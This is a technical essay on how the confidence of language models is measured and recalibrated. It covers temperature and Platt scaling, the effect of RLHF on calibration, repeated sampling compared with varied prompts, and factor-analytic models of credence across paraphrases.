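Temperature scaling uses labelled data to choose the temperature T in the softmax formula, instead of leaving the choice to the user. It selects the T that gives the lowest average log score on the labelled questions. With two possible answers, the correction divides the log-odds by T.

Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of the answers are right. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.80 are 1.39, so the best temperature is 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.12. It turns 0.95 into 0.80 and improves the average log score from 0.64 to 0.50. On other questions, the same temperature turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.70 into 0.60.

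Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the log-odds z:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to zero. Contextual calibration is the case where a is 1 and b comes from the "N/A" prompt instead of from labels. A non-zero b moves the cut-off between the two answers, so Platt scaling can change which one the model chooses. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the model's choice.

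Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula for the curve. It finds the function f that minimises

Σ_i (f(p_i) − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, on the condition that f never decreases. Suppose answers with readings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 50%, 70%, 60% and 85% of the time, with equally many answers at each level. The dip at 0.8 breaks the condition, so the method merges the two middle groups and gives both 0.65. The corrected values are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85, which no longer distinguish 0.7 from 0.8.

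### From image classifiers to chatbots

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular with tests on image and document classifiers. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, a single temperature reduced the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for isotonic regression. A much more flexible method, which recomputed each logit from all the others, raised the error to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the amount of labelled data.

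These networks needed correcting even though they had been trained to minimise the log score. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its log score on them by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new examples.

Language models mostly lose calibration after pre-training. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. That model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature turns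 a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't repair.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is the usual reference for this loss of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when they improve accuracy. The chat format may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training.

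Calibration seems to depend on the kind of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one also trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, was significantly worse. Imitation training uses the log score, which rewards accurate probabilities, while the preference training doesn't. The comparison covers only one family of models, but this difference in training could explain why *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that, for models that handle both images and text, fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. Those models had learned mainly from example responses.

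Raising the temperature also doesn't fix overconfident language. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still used confident phrases more often than hedged ones at the highest temperature.

### New subjects and new prompts

A fitted correction carries over to new subjects to some extent, but there is less reason to expect it to carry over to new prompts. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled questions and the new ones come from the same distribution. The success of one temperature on three evaluations suggests that the distributions don't have to match exactly. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted their correction on a general collection of example responses and report 10 to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three separate benchmarks. But their method predicts a different temperature for each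 token, because post-training doesn't distort all of a model's probabilities equally.

Kadavath and colleagues give more detailed figures for a related method, in which they added an output to a 52-billion-parameter model and trained the network to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The table compares the results of training only on trivia with the results of adding arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

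| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four subjects: AUROC | Four subjects: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results show that the ranking can carry over to a new task even when the probabilities don't. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) separated the arithmetic questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its Brier score was more than four times as high as when training included arithmetic. On story completion, even the ranking was poor, and P(IK) was low for almost every question. This method retrains the whole network, so a simple temperature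 might carry over better.

For new prompts, the evidence is mostly indirect. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested twelve models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on four styles of prompt. On one set of factual questions, the calibration error of the five largest models was between 0.31 and 0.48 without worked examples and between 0.17 and 0.37 with them. A correction strong enough for prompts without examples would probably be too strong for prompts with them. How the prompt presents the answer may matter too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

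No method was best for every model, dataset and prompt style. Without worked examples, Platt scaling reduced the large models' calibration error to between 0.23 and 0.28, which is still poor. Four of the five models still had Brier scores of about 0.29, although answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Platt scaling can produce a constant forecast by setting a to zero, so a good fit on representative questions shouldn't score much worse than that. Probably either the fitting went wrong or the labelled questions differed from the test questions. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well Platt scaling can work.

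### Re-marking a thermometer

One could defend recalibration by comparing it to re-marking a thermometer that responds to temperature but has the wrong scale printed on it. The model already distinguishes likely answers from unlikely ones, and the correction only changes the numbers attached to them. The success of a single temperature parameter supports this view, because an error that one number can correct on several tests looks like an error of scale.

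This defence works best with two options, where a temperature preserves the order of all the readings. With more options, a temperature preserves the order within each question but can change which question the model seems more confident about. Suppose the options in one question have probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and those in another have 0.52, 0.48, 0 and 0. At T = 2, the top answer's probability falls to 0.39 in the first question but only to 0.51 in the second.

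A more serious problem is that nobody has a set of known credences, so recalibration uses the frequency of right answers instead. This is like re-marking a thermometer with how often the roads were icy at each level of the mercury, rather than with known temperatures. The new scale would be useful to drivers, but it wouldn't give the temperature.

Credences of 0.95 and 0.76 are also different beliefs, not the same belief in different units. Only somebody with the higher credence should be willing to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the answer is right. Suppose two models choose the same answers, but the second model's log-odds are always three times the first's, so that when the first gives 0.70, the second gives 0.93. Fitting a temperature to each model on the same yes-or-no questions gives the second a temperature three times as high, and their corrected probabilities then match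 on every question. If the original readings were credences, the correction has erased a real difference between the models.

Recalibration can also produce different probabilities for models that seem equally sure. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time. A good correction would therefore turn 0.96 into 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5. This shows how much to trust each model, but not that GPT-3.5 was less confident.

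The corrected number also depends on the questions in the labelled set. Suppose answers with a reading of 0.95 are right 90% of the time on trivia and 60% of the time on a hard exam. Fitting a temperature to these answers gives 1.34 for trivia and 7.26 for the exam, so a reading of 0.95 on a new question could become 0.90 or 0.60, depending on which set was used. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model gets every labelled question right, the best temperature is effectively zero, which pushes every corrected reading to effectively 0 or 1. A model that is right 80% of the time will get every question right in about one in nine sets of ten.

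We can't tell from the labelled data whether the correction recovers what the model believes. The model's credence may be 0.76, with post-training having inflated its readings to 0.95, in which case the correction does recover it. But the model may instead have a credence of 0.95 and be wrong too often. The readings, the answers and the correction would be the same in either case.

Good calibration doesn't even require the model's own probabilities. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller network, to predict from the text of a question and an answer whether the answer was right. Without worked examples in the large models' prompts, its calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.09, far lower than Platt scaling achieved. BERT never saw the large models' probabilities, so its forecasts can't be their credences on a new scale. (They weren't especially informative either,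 with Brier scores of 0.22 to 0.24.)

### Is a temperature of 1 special?

Keeling and Street argue that the frequencies of a model's answers at an arbitrary temperature can't reliably indicate its credences, because any credence the model has is presumably encoded in the network's weights and shouldn't depend on a setting the user chooses. They suggest the temperature used in training, typically 1, as a non-arbitrary choice. Training repeatedly corrects the model's next-token predictions at this temperature, so these probabilities reflect what it has learned.

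This is a good reason to prefer a temperature of 1 for a pre-trained model, although probabilities of tokens still aren't credences about the world. It is much weaker for a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning. Take a group of yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, 70% of which have the answer "Yes". Training on the log score favours a probability of 0.7 for "Yes". But if the model answers "Yes" with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, its expected reward is

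0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest when p is 1. Even if the temperature is 1 throughout, this training pushes the model towards always saying "Yes", although "Yes" is wrong 30% of the time.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, the best new log-odds are

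new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in expected reward between "Yes" and "No") / λ

If λ is 0.2 and the pre-trained model is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 become 0.80, 0.95 and 0.998. Dividing the new log-odds by a temperature of 3.2 gives 0.61, 0.71 and 0.87, which are close to the original probabilities. This may be why a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues, although real rewards depend on people's preferences and not only on correctness.

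In this example, a temperature of 1 is still the one used in training, but the probabilities at that temperature partly reflect which answer earns the most reward. One could instead choose the temperature that best restores the pre-trained probabilities, which wouldn't require an answer key. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a related approach that uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing the parameters of either. But the result might be the model's credences from before post-training, which are out of date if post-training changed its beliefs as well as its way of answering.

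### Corrections that become part of the model

Suppose a weather forecaster learns that it rains on only 76% of the days when she is 95% sure of rain. The 76% isn't her credence if her editor simply substitutes it for 95% before publication, but it is if she becomes 76% sure herself. The correction comes from the same records in both cases, so deriving a number from known outcomes doesn't by itself prevent it from becoming her credence.

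P(IK) is closer to the second case than a fitted temperature is, because the training changes the network itself. It also responds to evidence, since Kadavath and colleagues found that it rose when the prompt included relevant source material or useful hints, although they had trained it only on bare questions. They also compared two models with similar abilities but different pre-training data, and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own performance than the other's. Much of what P(IK) measures may still just be how hard a question is for any model. More importantly, if P(IK) were the model's credence, we would expect it to affect which answer the model gives, but nothing in this training makes it do so.

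A model could also apply a correction itself. Somebody could tell it in the prompt that its 95% answers are right 76% of the time, and then let it answer or decline. If it began to decline bets worth taking only at a confidence above 0.76, then 0.76 would more plausibly be its credence than 0.95. But the track record is new evidence, and the model's credence might well have been 0.95 before reading it.

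## Repeated sampling compared with varied prompts

Asking a model the same question many times is a common way to measure its confidence, especially when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. If 62 of 100 answers are "Yes", the estimated confidence in "Yes" is 0.62. This measures how much the answers vary under one wording, but not how much another wording would change them. For a fixed number of answers, spreading them over many wordings usually gives a better estimate.

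### What repeated answers can recover

Suppose a model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.38 on one *Fight Club* prompt, and the software picks its single-token answer at random in those proportions. As Keeling and Street note, the share of each answer over repeated draws converges on its output probability. The standard error is about 0.05 after 100 draws and 0.005 after 10,000. Sampling is unnecessary if the token probabilities are available. But the probability of "Yes" was 0.91 on another of the four prompts, and more draws from the first prompt would not show this difference.

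Sampling can also distort the probabilities. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. With p = 0.5, that set would contain only "Yes", so all 100 answers would be "Yes". Keeling and Street therefore suggest p = 1, which keeps every token.

Repeated sampling is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every reasoning text r that the model might write:

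P(answer | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

A model could write far too many different pieces of reasoning before its answer for anyone to add up all their probabilities, so in practice one has to sample. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of writing reasoning that leads almost inevitably to "Yes" and a 40% chance of writing reasoning that leads to "No". After any one piece of reasoning, the token probability of "Yes" is close to 1 or 0, so repeated runs are needed to estimate the 0.6. But the prompt affects how likely each piece of reasoning is, so repeated runs of the same prompt can't show how a different wording would change the 0.6.

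The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a prompt's wording matter less. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each paraphrase of a question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212, but the average difference in confidence between two paraphrases fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. Sampling noise could explain a difference of at most about 0.14. For a Qwen model trained to reason, the difference was only 0.163, much of which may be noise.

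### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

Self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues, runs a step-by-step reasoning prompt several times and takes the most common final answer. It assumes that a result is more trustworthy if several different lines of reasoning lead to it (*Evaluation is all you need*, 2024). The original work used 40 runs per question, according to *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (2024). If ten runs of an arithmetic problem end in 18 seven times, 26 twice and 14 once, the method returns 18, and the share of runs that gave that answer, 0.7, can serve as its confidence.

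Voting improves accuracy only on questions where the model's most common answer is the right one. If each run on a yes-or-no question is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 runs is right 75% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 25% of the time. With more than two possible answers, 0.4 can be enough for the right answer to win, because the result also depends on how the wrong answers split the remaining votes, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out.

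Pooling runs also helps only if they differ from each other. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that repeated calls to the same scoring prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The models repeated their scores whether or not they were correct, so pooling them could add little. These figures come from the lowest reasoning setting, where we would expect the least variation.

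Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text, where the same answer can appear in different words. One samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose ten answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" are "Campbell-Bannerman" four times, "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" three times, "Asquith" twice and "H. H. Asquith" once. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping them by meaning leaves shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.61. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero.

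Grouping accounts for different wordings of the same answer, but not for the wording of the question. Low entropy also doesn't mean the answer is right. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) collected 50 answers from Llama 3.1 70B to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They picked 18 problems where the answers were fairly consistent but at most 10% matched the answer key. They checked these by hand and found that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous. On the other ten, the model apparently kept making much the same mistake.

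### A budget of 100 answers

The law of total variance splits the variation in an answer into a part that arises within prompts and a part that arises between them. Let Y be 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and choose the prompt at random from a large set. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | prompt)] + Var(E[Y | prompt])

The first term is the average variance of repeated answers to the same prompt. The second is the variance of the probability of "Yes" across prompts.

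Suppose the probability of "Yes" averages 0.6 over the prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The total variance of one answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The part between prompts is 0.15² = 0.0225, which leaves 0.2175 within prompts. If we use m prompts and ask each one n times, the variance of the average answer is

0.0225/m + 0.2175/(mn)

Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula for benchmark scores, with different questions in place of different wordings. A budget of 100 answers gives these results:

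| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0225 | 0.0022 | 0.157 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.049 |

The sampling variance is the same in every row because the total number of answers is the same. Repeating a prompt is therefore never better than using a new one for estimating the mean. Reading the token probabilities removes the sampling variance, so ten readings from ten prompts have a standard error of 0.047, slightly lower than that of 100 single answers.

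Somebody who uses one prompt and ignores the variation between prompts will also be overconfident about the result. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for 100 answers, a third of the true figure. For 1,000 answers it gives 0.015, but the true standard error is still 0.151. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern when language models judged which of two chatbot responses was better. With 100 comparisons from a single judge and prompt, the 95% confidence intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

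Using each prompt once is best for the mean, but it hides where the variation comes from. Sixty "Yes" answers from 100 prompts could mean that every prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, or that 60 prompts always produce "Yes" and 40 never do. Separating these cases requires repeats. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) recommends 20 to 30 answers per prompt for a simple split of the variance. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studies how to estimate the consistency of a model's answers to the same prompt, and favours making the numbers of prompts and repeats roughly equal, such as ten of each. (His prompts are different questions from a task, not rewordings of one question.)

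### Six wordings or one

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested how to divide a fixed number of answers between paraphrases and repeats. They used GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question they collected 6 or 12 answers and measured how much these varied in meaning, by turning each answer into a vector and adding up the variances of the coordinates. They then used the variation to predict which answers were wrong. They call the result calibration, but what they report is the AUROC, which measures discrimination. The figures for GPT-3.5 were:

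| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Asking six paraphrases once each did at least as well as asking one wording twelve times, with half as many queries. This supports the idea that the model is likely to be wrong when its answers differ between wordings, which would explain why averaging over prompts can improve estimates in ways that a single fitted temperature can't.

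Cox and colleagues also tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied without changing the prompt and is different from fitting a temperature to labelled data. This improved the AUROC but reduced accuracy, as expected when improbable tokens are sampled more often. The new mistakes may fall mostly on questions where the answers already varied, which would make them easy to flag and could explain the better AUROC. Paraphrasing improved the AUROC without reducing accuracy, and by more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system instructions did. The baseline was a randomly chosen paraphrase asked six times, so the gain can't come from paraphrases being individually better than the original wording.

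The benefit of paraphrasing depended on the model's training. With 12 answers per TriviaQA question, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC of Llama 2's chat version from 0.792 to 0.836, but raised the pre-trained version's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues conclude that training for chat made the model overfit to particular wordings. Another possibility is that this training made the chat model's answers to any one wording nearly identical, so repeated sampling added little information and any other source of variation would have helped.

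### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

Estimates of the prompt's share of the variance range from a few per cent to about half, partly because studies measure the variance of different quantities. Messing split the variance of an average score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, by source, using 200 questions, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for 80%, and differences between models, including which questions were hard for each, accounted for another 17%. The prompt terms made up 2.7%, leaving almost nothing for repetition.

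These are shares of the variance of an average, and averaging shrinks some components more than others. Messing divides the repetition noise by the full number of answers, 57,600, but divides the variance between questions by only 200. Repetition noise could therefore account for much of the variance of a single answer and still be a negligible share of the variance of the average. In the budget example, too, differences between prompts make up 9% of the variance of one answer but 91% of the variance of the average when a single prompt supplies all 100 answers.

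Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that changes to the prompt explained up to half of the variance in whether a given model's individual answers were right. The changes included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases. They ran each prompt only once, so the prompt's share includes any sampling noise, and they treat the figure as an upper bound.

The share also depends on which prompts and tasks one includes, so no single figure for prompt sensitivity will apply to every question. Messing left out a fifth prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because the software cut off many of the responses before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. In *p1* (2026), repeated answers to competition mathematics problems varied more than the average results of different system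 prompts, whereas the system prompts were easier to tell apart on a test of following instructions.

### Which variation bears on credence

Treating the share of "Yes" answers as the model's credence assumes that, at the chosen temperature, the probability that the model gives an answer equals its credence that the answer is correct. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. They say that work on self-consistency relies on it, usually without stating it.

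The assumption is strange for an agent that is trying to answer correctly. Somebody with a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* should say "Yes" every time, not seven times out of ten. Matta and colleagues themselves describe a rational agent as one that gives its most probable answer, so its share of "Yes" answers would be 1 at any credence above 0.5. Rewarding a model for right answers also pushes it toward always giving its most probable answer, so agreement between repeated answers may reflect the model's training more than its confidence.

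Keeling and Street object more generally that nobody has shown a mechanism by which a model's credence would reliably show up in the distribution of its answers. They accept that the distribution could in principle indicate a credence, provided that the temperature and sampling method don't distort it. Pre-training is perhaps the best candidate for such a mechanism, but it rewards a model for matching how often people write something, which doesn't require a belief about whether it is true.

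Using many prompts doesn't supply the missing mechanism. Keeling and Street suggest in a footnote that sampling answers across rewordings might deal with probabilities changing with the wording, but they think this would need its own theoretical justification. Cox and colleagues offer something like that justification. They define the model's "true" response distribution as the equally weighted average over all wordings of a question, and use a theorem from ergodic theory to show that the sample average approaches it as more wordings are sampled. But the equal weights are an assumption, and the result is still only an average of measurements.

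Variation between prompts is still more informative about credence than variation within them, at least for single-token answers. When a prompt is repeated, the randomness comes from the software that picks the token, so repeats add no information about the network beyond the token probability. Changing the prompt changes what the network computes. In the earlier example, 100 prompts could produce 60 "Yes" answers in two ways. If every prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, a credence of 0.6 is at least a natural explanation. If 60 prompts always give "Yes" and 40 never do, the model shows no uncertainty under any wording, and a credence of 0.6 doesn't explain any of the readings. Both cases have a mean of 0.6 and a total variance of 0.24, so a measure that adds the two kinds of variation together gives the same result for both.

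### When a paraphrase changes the question

Someone who thinks the model has a stable credence could reply that the prompts may not all be about the same proposition, as with the paraphrase about where the capital city is located. Even a paraphrase about the same proposition can carry evidence. "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, didn't he?" suggests that the person asking believes he did, which is some evidence that he did. A model could reasonably give different probabilities in these cases, and the variation between prompts would then overstate how unstable its credence is.

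Checking the paraphrases only partly answers this. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard. But the "didn't he?" version probably would too, since the answer is still "Yes".

The reply is much weaker for changes that have no meaning. Romanou and colleagues added spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt, and compared the worst result of this padding with the worst result of paraphrasing. Padding reduced accuracy more for seven of the eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced average accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, while paraphrasing made no difference. For Claude Opus 4.5, padding reduced it by 1.9 points and paraphrasing by 0.4. A line break doesn't seem to change the question or count as evidence about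 the answer. But it might stop a small model from answering in the required format, as Messing's fifth prompt did, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model's credence changed. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers would be a better test, if the model still gives those answers most of the probability.

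## Statistical models that treat prompts as indicators of one quantity

A latent-variable model can test whether different prompts measure the same thing, because it predicts how the readings under those prompts should vary together. If its predictions hold, the readings can be used to rank a language model's credences, but not to tell how high any of them is. No published study seems to have fitted such a model to token probabilities across paraphrases. Related studies find good agreement between prompts in the most capable language models and poor agreement in some small ones. Even good agreement may come from something other than belief, such as how hard the questions look.

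### The measurement model

Let x_ij be the log-odds of the reading for question i under prompt j. The measurement model assumes that

x_ij = a_j + b_j z_i + e_ij

Each question i has a latent value z_i that is the same under every prompt. If the language model has credences, z_i should be the log-odds of its credence in the answer. The offset a_j is the amount by which prompt j shifts the readings for all questions. For example, ending every question with "didn't he?" might raise all the readings for "Yes". The noise e_ij covers effects specific to one question under one prompt, such as the effect of a paraphrase that is clumsy for that question. The measurement model assumes that the noise under one prompt is unrelated to the noise under any other prompt and to the latent value.

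The loading b_j is how strongly the readings under prompt j respond to the latent value. Ignoring noise, if a prompt has an offset of 0.5 and a loading of 2, questions with latent values of −1, 0 and 1 have readings of 0.18, 0.62 and 0.92. Under a prompt with no offset and a loading of 0.5, the same questions have readings of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62. A prompt has a loading of zero if the language model answers "Yes" with the same probability for every question.

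This is a one-factor model from factor analysis, which Charles Spearman developed in 1904 to explain why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others. It is also close to item response theory, the standard theory of educational tests, in which a logistic curve converts a person's latent ability and a test item's difficulty and loading into the probability of a right answer. Here, questions take the place of people, and prompts that of test items. Token probabilities provide a number for each question and prompt, whereas ordinary tests record only whether an answer was right.

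If all the prompts have the same loading and equally variable noise, the best estimate of z_i is a plain average of the log-odds after subtracting the offsets. Otherwise some prompts deserve more weight. With noise variance s_j² under prompt j, the weighted estimate is

ẑ_i = Σ_j (b_j / s_j²)(x_ij − a_j) / Σ_j (b_j² / s_j²)

If two prompts are equally noisy, one with a loading of 2 gets four times the weight of one with a loading of 0.5. These weights don't depend on which answers are right, unlike the weights that Douven fitted to fifteen models' forecasts.

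### Predictions that could fail

The measurement model implies that a single number per question accounts for everything the prompts have in common. This restricts how the readings can vary together. If we choose units in which the latent values have a variance of 1, the covariance between the log-odds under prompts j and k is b_j b_k. Suppose four prompts have loadings of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their covariances are then:

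| Prompts | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The four prompts can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' covariances gives 1.5 each time (3 × 0.5, 2 × 0.75 and 1 × 1.5). The three products are equal whatever the loadings are, because each contains all four loadings once. These equalities, called the tetrad equalities, hold only approximately in real data because the covariances are estimates.

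Suppose that prompts 1 and 2 ask for "Yes" or "No", while prompts 3 and 4 use lettered options. If the lean towards "Yes" varies from question to question, prompts 1 and 2 share a source of variation that the other two lack. Say this raises their covariance from 3 to 4. The first product becomes 2 while the others remain 1.5, so one latent value can no longer explain the covariances. The average reading would not reveal this problem.

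The equalities also hold if the prompts have nothing in common, since all the products are then zero, so the covariances must also be clearly positive. The test needs at least four prompts. With three, there are three covariances and three loadings, so almost any positive covariances fit. Four prompts have two more covariances than loadings, and ten have 35 more, which makes the test much stricter.

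Another way to test the measurement model is to predict the reading under one prompt from the readings under others. A researcher could estimate the offsets and loadings of ten prompts on one set of questions, then take new questions, estimate each latent value from nine of the prompts and predict the reading under the tenth. If the *Fight Club* question has a latent value of 1 and the tenth prompt has an offset of −0.4 and a loading of 1.2, the predicted log-odds are 0.8, a reading of 0.69. Accurate predictions alone would not confirm the model, because an ordinary regression on the nine readings could also make them. The model's distinctive implication is that one number, the estimated latent value, predicts the tenth reading about as well as all nine readings do.

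If a language model is nearly certain about most answers, using log-odds could let tiny differences in probability dominate the covariances. Readings of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 2.3 in log-odds, slightly more than readings of 0.5 and 0.9 do.

### Why agreement can't fix the level

Suppose the four *Fight Club* prompts, with readings of 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.91, differ from each other by the same amounts in log-odds on every other question too. The measurement model then fits perfectly with equal loadings and no noise, but many different sets of offsets fit equally well:

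| Assumption | Offsets of the four prompts | Latent value | Implied credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offsets average zero | −0.78, −0.38, 0.12, 1.04 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| The first prompt has no lean | 0, 0.41, 0.90, 1.82 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| The last prompt has no lean | −1.82, −1.42, −0.93, 0 | 2.31 | 0.91 |

All three rows predict the same readings for every question, so choosing between them requires deciding which prompt or combination of prompts is neutral. Keeling and Street objected that this choice is arbitrary, and data on how the prompts agree cannot settle it.

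The same is true of scale. For any number m and any positive number s, replace

z_i by (z_i − m)/s, b_j by s b_j, and a_j by a_j + b_j m

The sum a_j + b_j z_i stays the same, so every prediction does too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, state this for their item response model and add two constraints to fix the zero point and the unit. These constraints are conventions and don't change the fitted response probabilities.

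The data still determine the order of the latent values and their relative spacing. Suppose three questions have latent values of 0, 1 and 3, which correspond to credences of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. Halving the latent values and doubling the loadings gives credences of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.82. Lowering the original latent values by 2 and raising the offsets to match gives 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73. In every version, the second gap in log-odds is twice the first. The relative spacing depends on the assumption that log-odds rise linearly with the latent value. If each prompt could have any rising curve, the data would determine only the order.

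Calibration methods adjust the two undetermined numbers, m and s. Contextual calibration sets m, temperature scaling sets s, and Platt scaling sets both. In terms of the measurement model, contextual calibration treats "N/A" as one more question and assumes that its latent value is zero. One could partly check this with several prompts, since the log-odds for "N/A" should be close to a_j + b_j z_0 under every prompt j, for a single value z_0. If they are, "N/A" behaves like an ordinary question, but it is still an assumption that z_0 is zero. Labelled questions can be used to set m and s so that the latent values match how often the answers are right, but this gives the level of the language model's credences only if those credences are themselves well calibrated.

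### Models fitted to decisions and correctness

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to fitting the measurement model to a language model's credences. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case they asked for 16 outputs. One was a numerical probability, two were choices from a scale, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet at given odds. For each decision, they assumed that

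log-odds of saying yes = a_j + b_j × log-odds of the latent belief

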